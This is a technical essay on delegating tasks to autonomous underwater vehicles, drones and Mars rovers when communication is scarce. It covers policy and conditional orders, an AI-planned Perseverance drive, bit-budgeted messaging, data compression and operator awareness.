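Miller built his policy interface for supervisors who must give orders well in advance, for circumstances they largely cannot anticipate. The supervisor assigns values to outcomes instead of specifying actions. Miller applied the interface to a battlefield communications network that received more requests than it could carry. Commanders stated how much different requests mattered, and an automated controller used those values to allocate the network's capacity.

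Each statement can specify who wants the information and its source, destination and content. One of Miller's examples gives any request for weather information an importance of 0.2. Another gives 0.8 to a weather request from a particular reconnaissance task, for data from one named satellite to one named division. Such a request matches both statements. The software uses the first match, so the commander has to put the statements in order, usually with the most specific first. In that order, the request gets 0.8. If the general statement came first, it would get 0.2, and the reconnaissance unit might receive no weather forecast without the commander ever finding out why.

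The controller can also give partial credit. A requester states how fresh, reliable or detailed the information should be, and the request's importance becomes the number of points for meeting it perfectly. This allows more sensitive choices, but it can produce ones the commander didn't intend. If the controller just maximizes total points, it will choose two requests worth 0.5 each over one worth 0.8.

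Superiors can have policies too. In one of Miller's diagrams, a commander values a request at 0.9, but the next commander up assigns 0.5 and has specified that the superior's value applies, so the request drops to 0.5. The top commander assigns 0.7 and has specified an average, so the final value is 0.6. The same arrangement could let a harbour authority set limits on a survey company's priorities before launch, so that nobody would have to settle a dispute between them during a ten-minute window.

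Policies have a serious weakness for a vehicle that is out of contact. An operator can tell from a route where the vehicle will go, but it is much harder to predict from a list of values what the vehicle will do in a situation nobody has described.

### Workload, predictability and competence

The operator has to balance the effort of giving and supervising the orders, how well they can predict the vehicle's behaviour, and the range of situations the vehicle can handle competently. Improving one usually makes another worse.

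In the harbour, the operator could give the AUV four corner points and let it plan its own survey lines. That would take a minute, but the operator wouldn't know which line the vehicle would be on at 11:00. The operator could instead enter both ends of all twelve lines, 24 points in total, and would then know where to look for the vehicle at any time. But the vehicle would be less competent, because it couldn't rearrange the lines to suit the tide. The operator could restore some of that competence by writing instructions for different tides, which would take still more work.

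No interface can remove this trade-off entirely because, as Miller reasons, delegation saves work only if the subordinate gets some authority to make decisions, and more authority saves more work. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, adds that automation can't save people mental effort if they have to know everything it is doing and why. He proposes that what the automation reports should depend on the original order. An operator who has delegated only the goal of a complete map needs to hear about gaps in it, while one who has specified each line also needs to hear about departures from those lines.

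Better software can let an operator give a short order without much risk, because the vehicle can plan well for itself in most conditions. But the operator must also know the limits of the vehicle's competence. Miller requires the supervisor either to keep the task within the subordinate's abilities or to provide more explicit instructions and oversight. An operator on a poor link can give the instructions but cannot oversee the task. Miller also concedes that a badly trained or mismatched subordinate can cause more work than it saves.

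Miller and Parasuraman therefore want the operator to choose how much to delegate each time. They call this adaptable automation, as distinct from adaptive automation, in which the system itself changes the division of work. Their argument also applies to long periods without communication, since a vehicle that is out of contact can't hand back a task that becomes too difficult.

### What experiments with plays found

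When Miller wrote *Delegation Architectures*, his group had not yet rigorously tested whether its systems improved performance. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) then provided some of the first evidence. The lead researcher was Miller's co-author Raja Parasuraman, not the Parasuraman who tested the signal-strength display. Participants used a simple Playbook to supervise up to eight robots in RoboFlag, a simulated game in which they tried to capture the flag of an equally large team.

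In the first of three experiments, in which the opposing team was unpredictably offensive or defensive, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened the missions. In the second, participants performed best when they could use both plays and manual waypoints, but they also reported a slightly higher workload. This fits the trade-off, since choosing how to give an order adds a task.

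The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract an order could be and in whether the operator could assign a play to one robot or to several. The flexible interfaces produced better results with four robots but had no advantage with eight. Participants with eight robots may have had no time to use the extra options. If so, operators of large groups of vehicles may also lack the time to write detailed orders.

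*Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) tested plays in a drone simulator. Six pairs of participants shared a pool of drones and searched neighbouring areas for vehicles. They used fully manual control, tools that helped them manage the cameras, or plays that directed both the flight and the camera. Their tasks, in order of priority, were dealing with high-value targets, tracking military vehicles, marking civilian ones and answering chat messages. The pairs were more accurate overall and had the highest combined score when they used plays.

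All twelve participants were men between 19 and 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week, and none had flown a drone. Six pairs is also a very small sample. More importantly for this subject, participants in both simulations could give new orders while the vehicles were working. The results support the claim that plays save effort, but they don't show how well an order works when the operator is out of contact for an hour.

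*Human-guided management of collaborating unmanned vehicles in degraded communication environments*, a 2010 MIT thesis, varied the communication link across many simulations, which included delays and missing connections. The simulations used a computer model of an average operator, and the model's results were statistically indistinguishable from the human data it was based on. A highly available link brought only relatively small gains when the vehicles were searching an area and discovering targets. Search is probably one of the easier tasks to delegate, because a vehicle can keep covering ground without waiting for a reply.

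### Conditional behaviour

An operator who can foresee a problem can give the vehicle an instruction that applies only if the problem occurs. The operator has then made the decision in advance, so no message is needed at the time. *Conditional Behavior* (Meyer and Schulte, 2021) presents this approach as a way for people to delegate to unmanned vehicles under "selective datalink availability", when the vehicle can use its link only at some times.

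The simplest instruction is "if this happens, do that", but an operator who will be out of contact has to specify more. The condition must be something the vehicle can measure, so an AUV should be given "if the last line took more than 30 minutes" rather than "if the current is too strong". The action needs a limit, so that a vehicle told to detour for an interesting object doesn't detour for forty of them. The operator must also specify what the vehicle does afterwards, such as returning to the point where it left its line.

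The vehicle's software can select a branch by comparing its latest measurements with each condition in turn. When a condition is true, the software checks that the action would not break a prohibition or use too much battery, then carries it out. If two conditions are true at once, the software needs an order of priority, much like the ordered statements in Miller's policy interface. It should also record which branch it took and why, because otherwise the operator will see only that the vehicle is somewhere unexpected.

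Each branch of a mission plan depends on a condition that can be true or false, so two branches give four combinations and ten give 1,024. An operator can think through four combinations unaided, but with ten branches they would need a simulator to search for combinations in which two instructions that are each sensible produce a bad result together.

### A harbour survey from order to outcome

The harbour AUV moves at 1.5 metres per second, so a line of 2.1 kilometres takes a little over 23 minutes, or 25 with the turn. The crew has put a modem on a buoy at the end where every second line finishes. Outside the immediate area of the buoy, piers and ship noise make contact unreliable. The operator gives this order:

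| Part of the order | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Area | Map a strip 2.1 km long and 600 m wide, in twelve lines 50 m apart |
| Deadline | Be at the pick-up point beside the buoy by 15:00 |
| Forbidden zone | Stay at least 100 m from the ferry berth |
| Battery limit | Go to the pick-up point if the charge falls to 20 percent |
| Object branch | If the sonar shows an uncharted object more than 1 m across, make one closer pass and return to the line; do this at most once between contacts |
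| Energy branch | If the forecast charge at the end of line 12 is below 20 percent, leave out lines 11 and 12 |
| Contact times | Be at the buoy from 08:50 to 09:00, and at the same time in every later hour |

The AUV starts at 08:00. Two lines take 50 minutes and each contact takes ten, so it should finish line 12 at 13:50, with more than an hour to spare. The operator expects it to use 11 percent of its full charge each hour and end with 34 percent.

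The timetable allows only one closer pass between contacts. A pass takes eight minutes, so after one the AUV would reach the buoy at 58 minutes past the hour, with two minutes left to report. A second pass would delay its arrival to six minutes past the next hour, and it would miss the contact.

At 09:20 the sonar shows an uncharted object 1.5 metres across. The AUV hasn't made a closer pass since its last contact, and the detour stays clear of the ferry berth, so the object branch applies. The AUV makes the pass, returns to its line and reaches the buoy at 09:58. Its status message gives the object's position and a charge of 77 percent, one percentage point below the plan.

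During the next hour the tide picks up. The AUV runs its propeller harder to stay on schedule and uses 16 percent, which leaves 61. At that rate the three remaining hours would take another 48 and leave only 13, so the energy branch applies and the AUV drops lines 11 and 12. It finishes line 10 at 12:50 with 29 percent. The operator receives ten of the twelve lines and the position of one object without having had to answer any questions.

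The period on which to base the forecast is another decision. The AUV used only the latest hour. If the operator had specified the average since launch, 13 percent an hour, the forecast would have been 22 percent and the branch would not have applied until 11:50. The result would have been the same that day because the lines to be dropped came last. If the operator had chosen to drop lines 7 and 8 instead, the AUV would already have surveyed them by then.

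### An event that no branch covers

Suppose instead that the tide stays slack and the sonar finds no objects, but at 11:00 a dredger begins work beside lines 7 and 8. Silt and bubbles from the dredger stop the sonar from imaging the seabed. None of the instructions applies, because the battery is fine, the AUV is on time and the forbidden zone is far away. The AUV follows both lines exactly and at 11:50 reports them complete with 56 percent of its charge left, so the mission appears to the operator to be going perfectly.

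The AUV finishes line 12 on time. After the crew has lifted it out and copied the data, someone finds an empty strip 100 metres wide on the map. Repeating the two lines would take 50 minutes, and there is no longer enough time before the deadline.

The operator gave the AUV a plan, and it followed the plan regardless of the result. If the operator had given it a goal instead, the AUV would have needed a test of success, such as usable depth measurements along at least 95 percent of each line. Lines 7 and 8 would have failed that test, and the AUV would have reported the failure at 11:50. The operator could have phoned the port office, learned when the dredger would stop and sent a short command to repeat the lines at the end. The AUV would then have finished at 14:50 with 23 percent of its charge, within every limit in the order.

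A branch that repeats any failed line would have worked without the phone call, provided the dredger had stopped by 14:00. The operator will probably add one to the next order, but the next surprise will be different. A measurable goal is more useful than another branch because it lets the AUV detect that it is failing even if nobody has foreseen the cause. The AUV may still have no good response, and what it may do if it then can't reach anyone has to be decided separately.

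### The daily plan on Mars

Rover teams have delegated in this way for much longer than most operators of underwater vehicles. People have planned the routes of NASA's Mars rovers for 28 years, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). They study the terrain and the rover's latest status, draw a route with waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send it through the Deep Space Network. The rover carries out the plan, and the planners see the result later and prepare the next one.

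On 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours, or about 1.6 metres a minute. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives a one-way signal time of about 20 minutes. At that speed, the rover could have driven some 65 metres in the roughly 40 minutes between sending a picture of a hazard and receiving a reply.

Between waypoints the rover uses AutoNav, software that steers it around obstacles. ScienceAlert's *NASA Rover Drove Across Mars Without Human Control for Two Days* notes that AutoNav can process images and plan a path while the rover is moving, and that the rover has more autonomy than earlier ones had. But AutoNav works only from the rover's viewpoint and can't plan far ahead. The people on Earth also have images from orbit, so they choose the general route and let the rover avoid individual rocks. A bad choice can strand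 a rover, as happened in 2009 when Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

NASA has also delegated some choices of what to study. Software called AEGIS lets a rover find rocks in its own pictures and point an instrument at those that best match criteria set by scientists, such as size or brightness. This is close to Miller's policy, since the scientists don't know which rocks the rover will find but can state in advance what would make one interesting. The rover can therefore take measurements after a drive before anybody on Earth has seen the new location.

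Rover planners also have an easier fallback than the harbour operator does, because a rover that meets something unexpected can usually stop and wait for the next scheduled contact, losing a day of work.

### Missions written by a language model

JPL used a generative AI, Anthropic's Claude, to plan the waypoints for Perseverance's drives of 8 and 10 December 2025. Claude is a language model that can also interpret images. The rover covered 210 metres on the first drive and 246 on the second, and JPL describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world. Claude did this planning on Earth, before the engineers sent the commands, so the rover's own software did the same job as on any other drive.

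Claude received orbital images, terrain-slope data and material from the team's years of experience with the rover. It identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, built a path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own waypoints and revised them. It then wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language. The engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that checked more than 500,000 variables.

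JPL's announcement states that the AI created the route without input from human route planners, but Anthropic reports that engineers reviewed the plans and made minor edits before the drive. In one place, ground images that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly than the orbital images did, and the rover drivers divided the route there more finely.

The two successful drives show that a language model can produce a mission that a real vehicle carries out on another planet, when experienced people supply the data and check the result, but they are too few to establish how often the model would make a dangerous mistake. The engineers estimate that this method could halve the time they spend planning routes, though that figure comes from the company that supplied the model.

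The harbour operator could use a language model in a similar way, by describing the survey in ordinary English and asking for the mission file. That might remove much of the work of writing a detailed order, which usually pushes operators towards shorter, less predictable ones. The new risk is that the mission runs perfectly but differs from the request. If the model leaves the ferry berth out of the file, a simulator that checks only whether the file is internally consistent will not detect the omission. The operator should therefore enter the forbidden zone, the deadline and the battery limit separately, and have ordinary software check the finished route against them before the AUV goes into the water.

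## Choosing what the vehicle sends

An AUV collects far more data than an acoustic modem can transmit, so the operator, or software following the operator's instructions, has to choose the small part worth sending during the dive. When the harbour AUV surveyed beside the dredger, it correctly reported that it had completed lines 7 and 8. The operator also needed to know how much of each line had usable depth measurements. A whole-number percentage takes only seven bits, but nobody had put one in the message.

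### A budget of bits

Suppose an AUV's link carries 3,000 bits a minute. A 300-bit-per-second modem could send that in ten seconds, but it also has to pause between transmissions, repeat lost messages and let other vehicles transmit. The AUV has four kinds of message to send: a 256-bit status report, a 128-bit alarm, a 2,000-bit summary of its latest seabed pictures, and a 12,000-bit thumbnail from a camera that faces the propeller.

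The selection problem is to choose the messages with the greatest total value to the operator's decisions whose combined length fits the bits available. If v is a message's value, b its length and B the budget, the software must:

make the sum of v as large as possible, while the sum of b ≤ B

Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem. With a handful of messages, a computer can simply try every combination. Assigning the values is much harder, because they depend on what the operator could still change after reading the message:

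value of a message = expected result of the best decision with it − expected result of the best decision without it

Suppose the operator must decide whether to recall the AUV. If fishing line has fouled the propeller and the AUV carries on, the ship will spend ten hours finding and recovering the drifting vehicle. If the propeller is clean, a recall will waste two hours. On an ordinary day the chance of a fouled propeller might be 2 percent. Carrying on then wastes 0.2 hours on average and a recall wastes 1.96, so the operator lets the AUV carry on. A picture that showed whether the propeller was fouled would save an average of 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes.

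Then the motor starts to draw too much current, and the operator puts the chance at 30 percent. Carrying on would now lose 3 hours on average and a recall 1.4, so without a picture the operator would recall the AUV. A picture would save those 1.4 hours, or 84 minutes. The thumbnail is still 12,000 bits, but it would now save seven times as much time. If the AUV were already too far away to receive a recall, the picture would not help with this decision, and the crew could look at it after the dive.

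The link carries 15,000 bits in five minutes. Suppose five image summaries, one a minute, are together worth 30 minutes of ship time because they might lead the operator to redirect the survey. They are worth more than the thumbnail on an ordinary day and less when the operator suspects a fault, and the link can't carry both:

| Message | Bits in five minutes | No sign of a fault | Fault suspected |
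|---|---|---|---|
| Status report, every minute | 1,280 | Send | Send |
| Alarm, every minute until answered | 640 | Nothing to send | Send |
| Image summary, every minute | 10,000 | Send | Drop |
| Thumbnail, once | 12,000 | Keep on board | Send |
| Total sent | | 11,280 | 13,920 |

The status reports are so short that dropping them would make the thumbnail arrive only about 25 seconds sooner. If the AUV kept sending the image summaries as well, the thumbnail would take almost 20 minutes to arrive.

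The operator also has to tell the AUV when its priorities change. They can request the propeller thumbnail after reading the alarm, which takes a message each way, or set a policy before launch that ranks the thumbnail above the summaries whenever the motor current is high. The policy is faster, but it works only for faults the operator anticipated.

### Making each message shorter

The AUV can fit more messages into the budget if each one takes fewer bits. Schneider (2013), in *Advances in Integrating Autonomy with Acoustic Communications for Intelligent Networks*, describes goby-acomms, communication software for underwater vehicles that he developed over several years of sea trials. The person who designs a message gives each measurement a minimum, a maximum and a number of decimal places, p. The software then uses only as many bits as it needs to tell the possible values apart:

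bits = log₂((maximum − minimum) × 10ᵖ + 1), rounded up

Salinity in the world's oceans lies between 25 and 40 on the usual scale. With two decimal places there are 1,501 possible values, which fit into 11 bits. A whole number between 0 and 5,000 takes 13 bits instead of the 32 that programmers often use. The vehicle and the ship both have the list of fields before the dive, so the message doesn't need to include the field names.

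Schneider's sample message holds ten sets of depth, temperature and salinity readings. He gives its length as 35 bytes, compared with 81 bytes in Google's Protocol Buffers, a general-purpose format. The field widths he lists add up to 38 bytes, still less than half the Protocol Buffers length.

Ordinary internet addressing would waste much of this saving. An Internet Protocol header takes at least 20 bytes. The smallest block of data on the Micro-Modem, a widely used acoustic modem from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI), is 32 bytes, so the header alone would fill 62.5 percent of it. Goby-acomms lets the designer make the address as short as a network of a few vehicles allows.

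### Taking turns

Even with short messages, a vehicle usually has more to send than the link can carry. Schneider's group found in a 2008 sea trial off Italy that simply ranking messages by priority can work badly. Their AUV listened for underwater targets and sent three kinds of message: possible contacts, tracks that combined several contacts, and its own status. Contacts and tracks ranked above status and were numerous enough to fill the link, so the operators could see where the targets were but no longer knew where their own vehicle was.

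Schneider's solution was to let the priority of each kind of message grow until the vehicle sends one:

priority = base value × (time since the last message of this kind ÷ time constant)

The base value is the message's general importance, and a shorter time constant makes the message's priority grow faster. In a 2010 trial, track reports had a base value of 4 and status reports 1.5, both with a time constant of 300 seconds. If the AUV had last sent a track report 20 seconds ago and a status report 60 seconds ago, the track report's priority would be 0.27 and the status report's 0.30, so the status report would go next.

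If every kind of message is always waiting, the AUV will send each one roughly in proportion to its base value divided by its time constant. The last column below applies this to four of the messages from the 2010 trial:

| Message | Length | Base value | Time constant | Approximate share of 40 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track of a target | 29 bytes | 4 | 300 s | 24 |
| Vehicle status | 27 bytes | 1.5 | 300 s | 9 |
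| Possible contact | 29 bytes | 2 | 600 s | 6 |
| Water measurements | 256 bytes | 1 | 1,800 s | 1 |

The formula ignores message length, which is central to the knapsack problem. The single set of water measurements would take up almost a fifth of the bytes. The operator can correct for this by giving long messages a lower base value, but has to remember to do it.

Schneider compared his method with simpler queues in a simulation that scored each message by its importance, its age and how long the receiver had gone without one of its kind. When the queue was full, his method scored highest if the need for a missing kind of message grew quickly. If that need grew slowly, always sending the message with the highest base value scored better. He argues that real operators are closer to the first case, which fits the experience of 2008. However, the scores came from a formula for what operators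 want, rather than from operators themselves.

### Sending only what has changed

An operator can often predict most of what a status report contains. An AUV that was heading north at 1.5 metres per second ten seconds ago is probably about 15 metres further north now. Schneider used this predictability to shorten position reports. The AUV and the ship both predict the next position with the same motion model, using only positions that the ship has already received. The AUV then sends the difference between the prediction and its own navigation reading. Small differences are the most common, so the software gives them the shortest codes.

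A position stored as three ordinary 32-bit numbers takes 96 bits. Schneider tested several versions of his method on recordings from two expeditions. On more than 60 hours of dives in the Tyrrhenian Sea, the best version needed an average of 8.7 bits to give a position to the nearest metre. On a 21-hour dive in the Arctic, where the AUV moved much more slowly, it needed 7.1 bits.

He then ran one version on an AUV at sea in 2012. It sent a position for every five seconds of the dive at an average of 11.1 bits each, a reduction of 88 percent, and used about an eighth of the link's capacity. The complete series also showed the AUV's dives and climbs correctly. The usual method, which sends the current position whenever the link is free, had recorded too few points to show them.

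With this method, each position depends on the one before, so a lost message delays all the later ones until the AUV repeats it. If the operator wants only the latest position, the method still uses fewer bits than sending full positions until about 65 percent of packets are lost, or more with some packet lengths. But each loss adds to the delay, so the operator may prefer a longer message that can be understood by itself.

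Robots that build maps can send less data in a similar way. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes the University of Colorado's Team MARBLE, which came third in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which robots searched underground courses for objects such as backpacks and mobile phones. The team's robots divided the space around them into cubes 15 centimetres across and marked each one as occupied, free or unknown. At regular intervals they sent a "diff map" containing only what they had mapped since the last one, and the base station combined these maps.

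If a robot maps the same amount of tunnel every minute and sends its whole map each time, after an hour it will have sent 1,830 minutes' worth of map. If it sends only what it has added since the last update, it will have sent 60 minutes' worth. The saving grows with the length of the mission, but a lost update leaves a hole in the operator's map until the robot sends it again.

An error in a robot's estimate of its own position can make its map show a wall across an open passage. Team MARBLE's robots limited the damage by using another robot's map only for areas they had not yet seen themselves. If that was not enough, the human supervisor could delete individual map differences at the base station. Sending the map in pieces therefore also made it easier to repair, provided the supervisor noticed the mistake.

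### Measurements that arrive in stages

A scientist may want a whole series of readings. During a 2009 trial in Lake Champlain, a small AUV measured how temperature changed with depth and sent its readings to the operator within a few minutes. Water temperature changes gradually, so the AUV began each message with one complete reading and then sent only the differences from it. In Schneider's worked example, this lets a 256-byte message hold 310 temperature readings rather than 256. The 21 percent gain is useful but much smaller than the gain for positions.

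The vehicle can also send a rough version of the whole series and then refine it. Schneider describes work by Chris Murphy of WHOI that does this with wavelets, a mathematical method for separating the broad shape of a signal from its fine detail. For temperature readings of 12.0, 12.2, 8.0 and 7.8 degrees, the simplest wavelet method first sends the average, 10.0, and then 2.1, which is how far the first half's average is above 10.0 and the second half's is below it. From these two numbers, the operator can work out that the water went from about 12.1 degrees to about 7.9. To recover the exact readings, the operator needs two more numbers, both 0.1 in size.

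If the contact window closes after the first two numbers, the operator still learns about the sharp change in temperature. An AUV that sent the readings in order would have delivered only 12.0 and 12.2, which show no sharp change. The method compresses long series better than short ones, so the vehicle has to collect readings for a while before it can send them efficiently. Schneider considers it better suited to measurements that can wait than to current positions. The method also works for images. In August 2011, a trial with vehicles from several laboratories used Murphy's system to pass images from one acoustic modem to the next.

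One vehicle can send both current and delayed reports. In the 2010 trial, Schneider's AUV also stored its position twice a minute and gave this history a base value of only 0.4, so more urgent messages went first when the link was poor. Operators received the missing parts of the track once the link improved, and could then see how the AUV had behaved.

### Pictures that a person can label

Compression reduces the data needed to send a picture but doesn't help the vehicle choose which picture to send. In *Do AUVs Dream of Electric Eels?*, Kaeli, an engineer at WHOI, treats this choice as a problem of meaning and trust. An AUV's software can sort pictures by colour and texture, but it can't identify one group as sand and another as rock. Kaeli uses "meaning" for the ideas that a person attaches to such data. The more of that meaning the operator can pass to the AUV, the more they can trust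 it to react sensibly by itself. But the operator must first see some of the data, so the acoustic link limits how quickly both meaning and trust can develop.

In his first method, the AUV sorts the pictures into classes during the dive. It sends one typical picture from each class, and the operator gives it a name such as "rocky" or "sandy". For the other pictures, the AUV needs to send only the class and position. It can then build a map of the seabed on the operator's screen, and the operator can tell the AUV which kind of seabed to look for.

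Kaeli demonstrates this with 2,800 pictures that an AUV took in the Stellwagen marine sanctuary in 2003. The software summarised them with five pictures. If each picture were a 12,000-bit thumbnail, sending all of them at 3,000 bits a minute would take almost eight days. Sending five thumbnails and a three-bit class number for every picture would take 23 minutes, not counting the time to send positions.

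The software has to create its classes before it has seen the whole area, and Kaeli acknowledges that the result is less stable than an analysis after the dive. If the AUV reaches a new kind of seabed and reorganises its classes, the name the operator gave to one of them may no longer fit. An operator who already knows the area can avoid some of this by storing classes on the AUV before launch. The AUV can then send a map without sending any pictures.

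His second method looks for things the software hasn't been trained to recognise. It finds places in a sonar image that differ from their immediate surroundings, groups similar ones together and keeps those that are rare across the whole survey. Kaeli applied it to sonar data from the search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The software picked out the wreckage and many geological formations. An AUV could send such anomalies to the operator and wait for a decision. Alternatively, it could inspect a fixed number of them on each survey line, so that the operator can still predict roughly where it will be.

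Both demonstrations used data from earlier dives. Kaeli gives no rate of missed objects or false alarms for either method, and he didn't test whether operators who received the summaries made better decisions or trusted the vehicle more.

*Streaming Scene Maps for Co-Robotic Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Girdhar, Cai and colleagues, 2019) describes a more detailed version of the labelled map. The software groups visual features into numbered labels as the robot moves, and creates new labels when the existing ones don't fit. It divides the seabed into cells, gives each cell its most common label and compresses the result as a small image. The operator can request typical pictures for any label to find out what it represents. WHOI describes a project to extend this to teams of robots, with operators using the same labels to state their interests.

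The software's settings determine whether it treats a reef as one kind of seabed or separates the individual species of coral. Finer divisions can make the map longer, so Girdhar and colleagues measured how much useful information each version contained. They compared the robot's labels with an expert's, using a quantity called mutual information:

I = sum of P(k, j) × log(P(k, j) ÷ (P(k) × P(j)))

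P(k, j) is the share of observations that the robot labels k and the expert labels j. P(k) is the share that the robot labels k, and P(j) is the share that the expert labels j. If the two sets of labels are unrelated, I is zero. If two kinds of coral are equally common and the robot separates them exactly as the expert does, I is one bit.

The researchers tried 36 combinations of settings in simulated missions over a real 10-by-10-metre coral reef, and also ran the system on a robot in a tank with artificial seaweed, stones and a crab. The experiments showed that they could adjust the map to the link's capacity. They didn't test whether a scientist could use the map to direct a mission. The acoustic system they planned to use had a peak rate of about 10,000 bits per second over one kilometre, far more than a long-range modem delivers.

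The robot can also choose pictures by what it needs to learn from the operator. In *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments*, Jamieson, How and Girdhar (2020) propose that it send the questions whose answers would most reduce its "regret", meaning how much worse its planned path is than the one it would choose if it knew the scientist's interests. A strange picture from an area the robot has already left may therefore be worth less than an ordinary one from a junction ahead. This resembles the value of a message in the propeller example, except that here the robot makes the decision and the operator supplies the information. In some low-throughput simulated environments, the method collected up to 17 percent more reward per mission than the next-best way of choosing questions.

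### What the filter leaves out

All of these methods depend on software that represents some things better than others. If the AUV reports no objects, the operator can't tell whether there were none or the software failed to recognise them.

The message format alone can cause a reading to be lost. In goby-acomms, a value outside its permitted range arrives as missing. Schneider's sample message allows temperatures from 0 to 40 degrees, which suits most of the ocean, but polar seawater is often slightly below zero and water from a hot vent can be far above 40. An operator looking for vents could receive a blank when the vehicle reaches one, and might assume that the thermometer had failed.

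A map can also omit small objects. Girdhar and colleagues give each cell its most common label, so a crab that accounts for only a few of the visual features in a sandy cell doesn't appear on the map. The operator can request pictures labelled "sand", but those will be typical ones, which probably won't include the crab. Smaller cells would help, but they would make the message longer.

Each of Team MARBLE's robots had to detect an object five to ten times before reporting it. This kept many false alarms off the link, but the supervisor would never learn of an object detected only four times. The team also hadn't trained the visual detector to recognise mobile phones, which were too small, or a cube with changing colours. The robots found these by their Bluetooth signals instead, so in a real search they could fail to report a phone with a flat battery even in full view of the camera.

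One countermeasure is to send some pictures chosen at random instead of by the software. On an ordinary day, the AUV with 3,000 bits a minute has 744 left after its status report and image summary. That is enough for one random thumbnail about every 16 minutes, or some 30 in an eight-hour dive. If the software fails to recognise something that appears in 5 percent of the pictures, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one of the 30 will show it. If the object appears in one picture in a thousand, the chance is only 3 percent. Random sampling is therefore a good way to check whether the classes fit the seabed, but a poor way to find a single wreck. These figures assume that the operator will recognise the object in a thumbnail. Neither Kaeli nor Girdhar and colleagues report a trial of random sampling.

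Sending raw data on request has better support from the field. Lindzey and colleagues found the sunken car this way with NUI. The request used little bandwidth because the vehicle kept the full data on board and sent only a few pictures. But the operators knew where to look because the car was visible on the sonar map. If the vehicle's filter had removed it from the map, they wouldn't have known which photographs to request.

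The vehicle can also report its confidence. Team MARBLE's supervisor received each object report with a confidence value, a position and a compressed picture, and could correct the type or position before submitting it to the judges. The picture is important because a detector can give high confidence to a wrong identification, especially in surroundings that differ from its training data. The team's third place shows that a person could work with such reports in an hour-long search, but not how much the confidence values contributed. Those values also cover only the objects a robot has reported, so the supervisor can't use them to find objects it missed.

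For those, the operator needs to know where the vehicle has looked and how well. Team MARBLE's maps help because they mark unknown space separately from free space, so an unexplored side passage doesn't look like an empty one. A survey AUV could also send the percentage of usable soundings on each line and the number of possible detections that fell below its reporting threshold. If that number jumped from two to forty, the operator would have a reason to request a picture.

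## Awareness and trust when the vehicle rarely reports

A well-chosen report can still mislead an operator who reads it half an hour later. The harbour AUV sends its status from the buoy at 09:58, leaves at 10:00 and should be back in contact at 10:50. At 10:30 the operator's screen still shows it beside the buoy with 77 percent charge. Both details were correct at 09:58, but by 10:30 the AUV should be more than a kilometre and a half away, returning along line 6.

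### Age of information

The age of information measures how out of date the operator's picture is:

age of information = present time − time at which the vehicle measured the newest report received

Data measured at 09:58 are 32 minutes old at 10:30. This age differs from latency, which covers only the report's journey. A report can travel through the water in ten seconds and still be an hour old when the operator uses it. Age has to be counted from the measurement, because a vehicle may store a report before sending it. If the AUV measures its battery at 09:40 and sends the figure at 09:58, the figure is already 18 minutes old on arrival, but software that stamps reports as they come in would show it as new.

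When a vehicle reports regularly, the interval between reports can matter more than latency. Suppose an AUV 15 kilometres away sends its status every minute and each report takes 11 seconds to arrive. The age climbs from 11 seconds to 71, then drops back when the next report comes in, so it averages 41 seconds. Lost messages raise the average quickly. If the link loses a share p of the reports at random:

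average age = delivery time + interval × (1 + p) ÷ (2 × (1 − p))

With half the reports lost, the average is 101 seconds, because several reports in a row are sometimes lost. A faster modem would hardly change this, but sending a report every 30 seconds would cut the average to 56 seconds.

### Where the vehicle could be

An AUV that moves at 1.5 metres per second can travel 2,700 metres in 30 silent minutes. If the operator knows nothing about its direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of that radius, which covers almost 23 square kilometres. More generally:

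search radius = error in the last position + (vehicle's speed + current) × age

A current of 0.2 metres per second would add another 360 metres. The operator can narrow the area considerably by using the plan. Suppose the AUV stays within 25 metres of its route and travels up to 10 percent more or less distance than planned. It must then be in a narrow strip around its expected position:

| Time since measurement | Radius without a plan | Area without a plan | Area with the plan |
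|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 90 m | 0.025 km² | 0.0009 km² |
| 10 minutes | 900 m | 2.5 km² | 0.009 km² |
| 30 minutes | 2,700 m | 22.9 km² | 0.027 km² |
| 60 minutes | 5,400 m | 91.6 km² | 0.054 km² |

After 30 minutes without a report, the plan makes the area about 850 times smaller. The advantage keeps growing, because doubling the time without a report quadruples the circle's area but only doubles the strip's.

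Conditional instructions make the vehicle's position even less certain. The harbour AUV may make one eight-minute pass over an object between contacts. At 10:30 it should be 450 metres along line 6, but if it has made a pass, it could still be 120 metres from the end of line 5. The two places are about 330 metres apart, so a boat could search both quickly. An order with ten such branches could leave the operator with many more places to check.

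The strip is also reliable only while the AUV is following its order. If the steering has failed, the crew has to use the circle instead. If the propeller has stopped, they can use the smaller area that the current could have carried the vehicle to. A useful map would therefore show the vehicle's expected position along with the areas it could have reached after a failure.

### How each level of awareness decays

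The three levels of situation awareness go out of date at different rates. In the earlier harbour example, the tide picked up after 10:00 and the AUV started using 16 percent of its charge per hour instead of 11. At 10:30 the operator, who doesn't know this, would estimate the charge at about 71 percent when it is about 68.

That is a small error in perception. The error in comprehension is larger, because the operator believes the AUV is almost exactly on plan when it is using energy nearly 50 percent faster than it should. The error in prediction is the largest. The operator expects twelve lines and a final charge of 33 percent, but the AUV will soon drop two lines.

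Long gaps between reports also change the order in which the operator works. With a live display, the operator perceives first and predicts last, but when the latest report is 32 minutes old, the operator has to predict even where the vehicle is now. A misunderstanding about the tide therefore affects that estimate too.

Some information lasts much longer than the rest. A wreck will be in the same place tomorrow, while a propeller can pick up fishing line a second after the AUV reports that it is clear. For quantities that change gradually, a rough estimate of how long a reading stays useful is:

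useful life = smallest error that would change a decision ÷ fastest likely growth in the error

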